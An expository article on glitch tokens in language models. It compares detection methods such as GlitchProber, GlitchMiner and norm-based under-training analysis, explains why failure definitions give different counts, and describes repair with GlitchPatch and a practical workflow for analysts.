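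In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded two kinds of activity inside the model as it read a token: attention weights, which control how much each position in the text draws on the others, and values from the feed-forward parts of the layers. In Llama 2, both were distributed differently for faulty and normal tokens, especially in the later layers.

GlitchProber prompts the model with a small sample of tokens to see which ones fail. It then trains a classifier to recognise the internal activity that goes with failure, and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86 on five models. The model still has to process every token once, so this method is slower than a calculation on the embeddings.

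Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the beginning of the answer, and calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*_N log *p*_N)

Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and about 6.9 if it divides the probability equally among 1,000 tokens. To avoid calculating entropy for the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner starts at one token and takes its 32 nearest neighbours. It uses the gradient to quickly estimate each neighbour's entropy, then tests the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy is the starting point for the next round.

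In all ten models that Wu and colleagues examined, faulty tokens had higher entropy on average than normal ones. But a search for high entropy could miss tokens that a model gets wrong confidently and consistently. For example, ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" over many attempts.

### What counts as a failure?

Studies of the same model can differ more than a hundredfold in how many problem tokens they find. The table shows four results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo tested the base version, and the others tested the chat version.

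| Source | Definition of failure | Failing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1 per cent in all three prompts | 20 of the 639 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Another token is more probable in all three repetition prompts | 532 of the first 2,000 selected |
| *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* | The model fails to repeat the token, spell it or count its characters | About 2,300 (calculated from the published recall) |
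| Zhang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat the token in one prompt | 6,425 |

The last two rows are surprising because a test with three ways to fail should catch more tokens than a test with one. The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. The three-task study began the model's answer for it, with text such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", while Zhang and colleagues only asked the model to repeat the token.

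A broad definition of "glitch token" also includes tokens that had plenty of training. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* covers seven models with three vocabularies, a total of 182,517 tokens, and identifies 7,895 glitch tokens. Averaged over the models, these made up 2 to 3.4 per cent of the text in three public collections of prompts and conversations. One of them is "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled when asked to put hyphens between the letters, and measures of under-training should not be expected to find a word like that.

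The number of problem tokens Tang and colleagues found depends on the definition used. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11,733 tokens failed the repetition task, 16,579 failed repetition or spelling, and 22,026 failed at least one of the three tasks. Current models also often fail at repetition alone. Across the ten models, between 7 and 10 per cent of the vocabulary failed that task, including 16,884 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

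### A direct comparison

Wu and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they applied the same test to three methods. They counted how many of the first 1,000 and first 2,000 tokens selected by each method failed, and averaged the results over ten models.

| Method | Failing tokens in the first 1,000 | Failing tokens in the first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 83.0 |
| Land and Bartolo | 553.9 | 885.6 |
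| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7 per cent more tokens than Land and Bartolo's simpler method in the longer list, but three of the ten models account for almost 80 per cent of the difference. In Llama 2 it found 532 tokens against 186, while in Qwen2.5-7B it found 1,839 against 1,893. For Llama 3.1 8B, Land and Bartolo's method was ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, 664 to 568, but fell behind in the longer list. A norm-based method seems to find the most obvious cases early and then run out of them.

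The comparison may favour GlitchMiner in two ways. One of the three prompts used to test whether a token fails is also the prompt GlitchMiner uses to measure uncertainty. Wu and colleagues also describe Land and Bartolo's method as a search for small norms, but for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma, the method uses cosine distance from untrained tokens. If Wu and colleagues ranked the Gemma models' tokens by norm, they tested a weaker version of the method.

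GlitchHunter was much less precise in Wu and colleagues' test than its developers reported. For the Llama 2 chat model, the developers counted an average of 1,494 correct detections, while Wu and colleagues found 126 failing tokens in GlitchHunter's first 2,000 selections. Much of this gap may come from the definitions, because only the developers counted tokens that the model can repeat but not spell.

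### Repairing the tokens

Once a developer knows which tokens fail, they can repair most of them by substituting shorter tokens. Tang and colleagues built GlitchPatch for developers who can't change a model that is already in use. For each failing token, it looks for ways to spell the same text with tokens that passed all the tests. It tries up to eight of these spellings in prompts and stores the best one if it also passes a separate set of checks. When the failing token appears in a user's text, GlitchPatch gives the model the stored replacement.

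Deleting the merge that creates a failing token causes new problems, because other tokens may depend on it. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", a normal token, and the model then failed on that word. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merges in two models, and the overall share of failing tokens rose in both.

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of failing tokens across the ten models from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. Easier spelling and counting can't explain most of the improvement, since GlitchPatch also repaired 82 per cent of the tokens that had failed the repetition task. It didn't affect any normal tokens, because it replaces only tokens on its list.

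The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On questions about named things, exact copying and code completion, average accuracy on text with failing tokens rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent. Preparing the replacements took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and a developer has to repeat this whenever the model or its tokenizer changes.

GlitchProber can also repair faulty tokens by adjusting the model's internal activity to be closer to its activity for normal tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that it repaired 50.1 per cent of the faulty tokens in their five models. When Tang and colleagues tried it on their ten models, it repaired 24.6 per cent.

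### A practical sequence

An analyst with a new open model can begin with the tokenizer and set aside the unreachable tokens, which would otherwise clutter the rankings. The analyst can also collect reference tokens at this stage, such as reserved entries and the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses. If the vocabulary omits those bytes, the analyst has to use reserved entries or padding rows.

The next step is to plot each token's norm against its distance from the centroid and inspect the tokens with the highest and lowest values on each measure. If the embeddings are untied, the input and output matrices each need their own plot. Tokens that form a separate cluster aren't always poorly trained. In Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model that extends an existing vocabulary, Land and Bartolo found that the added tokens formed their own cluster, but only a few were under-trained.

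Marking the reference tokens on the plot shows which end of the distance range to search for problem tokens in this model. If the reference tokens form a tight group, the analyst can average them and rank the whole vocabulary by distance from that average. The average should exclude any that lie among ordinary tokens. Land and Bartolo found that special tokens such as "&lt;mask&gt;" often look trained, probably because guides and code about language models contain their names as ordinary text.

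Prompting then shows which candidates fail. Several prompts are better than one, and the analyst should check that the tokenizer keeps the candidate as a single token in each. It also helps to give the model the same string split into shorter tokens. If the model can repeat the split version but not the single token, the problem is probably the token rather than the task.

For models that return only text, Land and Bartolo put the candidate tokens in a list of passwords inside Python code and ask the model to repeat each password unchanged on its own line. They found that this prompt caused fewer false alarms than other prompts.

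A small random sample from outside the shortlist gives only a rough estimate of how many problem tokens the ranking missed. In OLMo v1.7, the shortlist missed 16 tokens out of more than 48,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely have contained none. With no failures in the sample, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would still be about 150 missed tokens. Testing the whole vocabulary finds every token that fails a given set of prompts, but for the largest vocabulary that Tang and colleagues tested, three tasks per token required almost 800,000 prompts.

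If the training data are public, the last step is to tokenize them with the model's tokenizer and count how often each confirmed token occurs. A count near zero supports under-training as the cause. If a failing token is common in the data, its failure needs another explanation, such as a difficult task or a change in the tokenizer software since training.
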